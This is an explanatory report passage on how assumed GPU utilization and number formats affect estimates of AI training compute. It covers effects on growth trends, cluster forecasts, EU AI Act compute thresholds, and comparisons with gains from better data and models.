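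The Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the assumed number format can affect a compute estimate. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) lists 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million hours on H800 GPUs, with support for 8-bit training. That works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 327 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. The H800 has the same peak speeds as the H100, 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3's utilization was therefore 33% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Assuming 30% of the 8-bit peak would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 1.8.

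For training runs that mix number formats, Pedersen and colleagues calculate a combined peak from the time each part of the work would take at the peak speed of its format. If DeepSeek-V3's training had done half its FLOP in each of two formats, the combined peak would be 1,319 trillion FLOP/s and the utilization rate would be 25%.

DeepSeek-V3 and Beam are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks ("experts") and send each token through only a few. Epoch AI counts only the active experts. Counting all 501.3 billion of Beam's parameters would overestimate its compute by a factor of 21.

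Developers can get this wrong too. One mixture-of-experts job at NVIDIA had a reported MFU of 54%, among the best in the company's clusters, but Pedersen and colleagues measured 26% using the chips' counters. The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software had counted FLOP as if the experts processed all 2,048. Correcting the count lowered the MFU to 18%.

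A single default utilization rate is hardest to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts many tasks and then trains on the results. For Beam, Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, with between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generating attempts for every one that trained the model. Only 16% to 20% of the GPUs were therefore training the model. The others generated text one token at a time, which is usually limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic.

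Assuming 30% utilization for all 10,500 GPUs over 28 days gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the compute counted for pretraining. This estimate is almost certainly far too high. A more reliable method would count about two FLOP per active parameter for each generated token and six for each token used in training, but it requires developers to publish both token counts.

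## What errors in utilization do to compute trends and forecasts

Hobbhahn was one of the six authors of the paper that these compute estimates were for. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 notable models from 1952 to 2022 and fitted trends to their training compute:

| Period | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Growth per year |
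|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All (19) | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3× |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3× |

"Large-scale" models used far more compute than others of their time. The first was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

Earlier studies had found very different doubling times. Amodei and Hernandez found 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and Alex Lyzhov found more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Utilization can't explain such gaps. A 3.4-month doubling time means compute grows 11.5-fold a year, compared with 4.3-fold for the regular-scale models. Utilization would have had to rise nearly 400-fold in six years to account for the difference. Sevilla and colleagues instead attributed the differences to small samples and to fitting one trend to two groups of models.

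### Random errors mostly cancel out

To calculate the intervals, Sevilla and colleagues fitted each trend to 1,000 random resamples of the models. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale. They chose a factor of two because the operation-counting and GPU-time methods had differed by about that much on the few papers where they could use both.

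Errors like these hardly affect the trend. With 72 models spread evenly over 12 years, they would typically change a 5.7-month doubling time by about 1%, or less than two days. The width of the interval, from 4.3 to 9.0 months, therefore comes almost entirely from the choice of models.

Some estimates are off by much more than a factor of two. Lyzhov calculated that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. In Epoch AI's more recent data, GPT-3 took about 480 times as much, so one of the two ratios is wrong by a factor of about 300. Two doubtful entries can distort the trend in record-setting models more than any plausible error in utilization. Including AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master slowed that trend to a one-year doubling time after 2015, while excluding them left it about as fast as in 2010 to 2015.

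The random multipliers are also independent across models, but errors in utilization are often correlated, because an analyst who assumes 30% utilization for one model will probably assume it for the next.

### A constant error changes the level, not the slope

Taking logarithms turns the GPU-time formula into a sum:

log C = log T + log N + log P + log U

Analysts can estimate training compute by multiplying the training time, the number of chips, the peak FLOP/s of each chip and the utilization rate. If an analyst's utilization rate is always k times the true rate, every compute estimate is also k times the true value. On a logarithmic chart, the whole trend line moves up by log k and its slope stays the same.

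It is easiest to judge the size of the shift in months of growth. Epoch AI gives a growth rate of 4.4 times a year since 2010, for notable models released up to September 2025. (The regression table on the same page gives 4.7, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier version of the data.) Hobbhahn's range of 30% to 75% spans a factor of 2.5. At 4.4 times a year, that is:

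log 2.5 ÷ log 4.4 = 0.62 years, or about seven months

If every model had run at 75% utilization while Epoch assumed 30%, the corrected trend line would reach each level of compute seven months earlier, which is a small shift in a trend covering 15 years.

Epoch may not have assumed the same utilization for every model, though. Its guide recommends 30% or 40%, but a footnote in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI's web summary of the paper, reads "we often assumed that the GPU utilisation rate was 10%." For a model that ran at 30%, assuming 10% would make the compute estimate three times too low, which is outside the range of the random multipliers.

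The footnote doesn't specify which models the 10% assumption applies to, so its effect is unclear. If it applies to models of all ages, it would mostly shift the level of the compute estimates, with less effect on their growth rate. If it applies mainly to older models, whose papers tend to give fewer details, it would make the trend too steep. For example, if estimates for the first half of a 12-year period were a third of the true values and those for the second half were right, the fitted annual growth factor would be about 15% too high, so true growth of 4.4 times a year would look like 5.0.

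### What an unnoticed drift does

Utilization can also change over time while analysts assume it is constant. Suppose it rose from 25% to 50% over six years, a factor of 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, per year. If analysts who assumed constant utilization estimated that compute grew by a factor of 4.4 per year, the true factor would be 4.9, and the doubling time would be 5.2 months instead of 5.6.

This calculation assumes that every estimate comes from GPU time and a guessed utilization rate. If half the estimates, spread evenly over the period, came from counting operations, the hidden growth would be about 6% a year instead of 12%.

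A drift of this size is small, but the published interval of 4.3 to 5.2 doesn't account for it. Epoch AI assumes its estimates are unbiased, so the interval covers only the scatter of models around the trend. Adding 12% to the central figure of 4.7 gives 5.3, just outside the interval.

There is some evidence on whether utilization has really drifted. In a separate analysis of leading models since 2018, Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute among the other factors in the GPU-time formula. The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, training time 1.53 times and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. (These multiply to 3.6, less than the measured growth of 4.2 times a year, because different models lack data for different factors.)

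Only 22 of the models had known utilization rates. Among them, utilization rose by about 1.1 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. This would account for 7% of the growth in compute, as a share of the logarithms:

log 1.1 ÷ (log 1.69 + log 1.53 + log 1.41 + log 1.1) = 0.07

Epoch AI left utilization out of its main result because both the sample and the trend were small. Epoch's interval includes both the 12% drift in the example and no drift.

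The 22 models may also have unusually high utilization, since developers are more likely to publish a high rate. Many of the recent runs in NVIDIA's surveys had utilization well below 30%, as did Reflection's Beam. If typical utilization has fallen, the error would overstate compute growth instead. A fall from 50% to 25% over six years would make growth of 3.9 times a year look like 4.4 times.

Changes in number format can also create a false drift. Suppose developers gradually switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, and analysts switch to the 8-bit peak but still assume 30% utilization. On chips like the H100, where the 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, this doubles the estimates for newer models relative to older ones. If the chips do only 1.5 times as much work per second in 8-bit, some of the apparent growth comes from the fixed 30% assumption.

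### Utilization can't drive growth for long

Utilization can't rise above 100%, whatever its trend has been. The rates above 100% in the P100 benchmarks came from counting FLOP that the GPU didn't perform. Going from 30% to 100% would multiply training compute by 3.3, which is less than ten months of growth at 4.4 times a year. Going from 30% to a more realistic 60% would add less than six months of growth.

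If utilization grew by a factor of 1.1 a year, it would rise from 30% to 100% in under 13 years and could then rise no further. Compute growing by a factor of 4.4 a year would increase 2.7 million-fold in ten years. Better utilization could contribute at most a factor of 3.3 to that increase, and the rest would have to come from more chips, faster chips and longer training.

### Estimating a planned cluster

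In a forecast, utilization matters in a more direct way, because nobody can count the operations of a training run that hasn't happened. Consider a planned cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with the same 16-bit peak as those that trained Beam, 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. If all of them train one model for 100 days, the GPU-time formula gives:

8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × U = 1.94 × 10²⁷ × U

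The table also shows what 10²⁶ FLOP would cost on these GPUs, at an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Utilization | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (Beam's implied rate) | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 396 | $285 million |
| 30% | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 171 | $123 million |
| 40% | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 129 | $93 million |
| 50% | 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 103 | $74 million |

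The largest run in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 100 days, the planned cluster would pass that total at 30% utilization or more, but would reach only half of it at Beam's rate.

Raising the assumed utilization from 30% to 50% raises the forecast by a factor of 1.7, or about four months of growth. That is probably less than the uncertainty about when the cluster will open and how many of its chips will be used for a single model.

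The cost column comes from dividing by utilization:

cost = training compute × price per GPU-hour ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate)

A cost estimate that assumes 30% utilization when the true rate is 60% will be twice as high as it should be. As with compute, a constant error leaves the growth rate of costs unchanged. If the developer publishes its GPU-hours, the estimate doesn't need utilization. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $8.4 million at $3 each, however efficiently the GPUs ran.

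### Why a factor of two matters in law

A factor-of-two error is tolerable in a trend that spans many orders of magnitude, but much more serious when a law sets a compute threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), its provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

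In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based way of estimating training compute, which are essentially the GPU-time and operation-counting methods. WilmerHale adds that providers must keep records of how they made their estimates. (Heim and Sevilla, two of the authors of the three-eras paper, also worked on an outside study for the Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*.)

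Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 35 days, using 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would do 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30% utilization the total is 9.0 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, and at 40% it is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above it. Both rates are within the range that Epoch AI considers typical.

In Epoch AI's list of notable models, 19 have compute estimates within a factor of two of 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 below it and 8 at or above it. Not all of these estimates depend on utilization, but for those that do, a wrong guess about utilization could easily put the model on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ threshold.

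According to PPC Land, a news site, the guidelines require estimates to be accurate within 30%. If a GPU-time estimate assumes 40% utilization and is otherwise exact, the true utilization must be between 28% and 52% to meet that requirement. Epoch's typical range of 30% to 50% falls just within that interval. An assumption of 30% would allow only 21% to 39%, and neither interval includes Beam's 13%. Developers shouldn't have to guess, since they can count their own model's operations or measure its utilization, but outsiders checking a developer's figure often can't do either.

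### How much capability a FLOP buys

Even a perfectly accurate utilization estimate would give only the amount of arithmetic in a training run. It would not measure how good the resulting model is, which can change quickly for other reasons.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure some of those reasons. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe and a public training dataset, then trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, reaching the same performance took about 44 times less compute in 2025 than in 2019. The experiments were tiny by the standards of leading models, and the benchmarks were fairly easy. Still, the gain is far larger than the factor of 3.3 between 30% and perfect utilization.

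A recent change at OpenAI is harder to break down. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (models that have finished pretraining but not the later stages) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

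Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times faster. The probability the models typically assigned to the correct token rose by 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

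OpenAI's chart plots log-perplexity against dates, and Raschka wished it had training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the acceleration came from more compute and how much from getting more out of each FLOP. Higher utilization could have contributed by getting more compute from the same chips, but the chart doesn't show how much came from that rather than from buying more chips or improving the data.

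In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers the fairly mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research and quickly caught up on compute. That would explain a sudden break, but it still mixes compute with efficiency. Testing it would require each model's training compute, which the chart doesn't show.

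Log-perplexity is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training stages and the shift to reasoning models.
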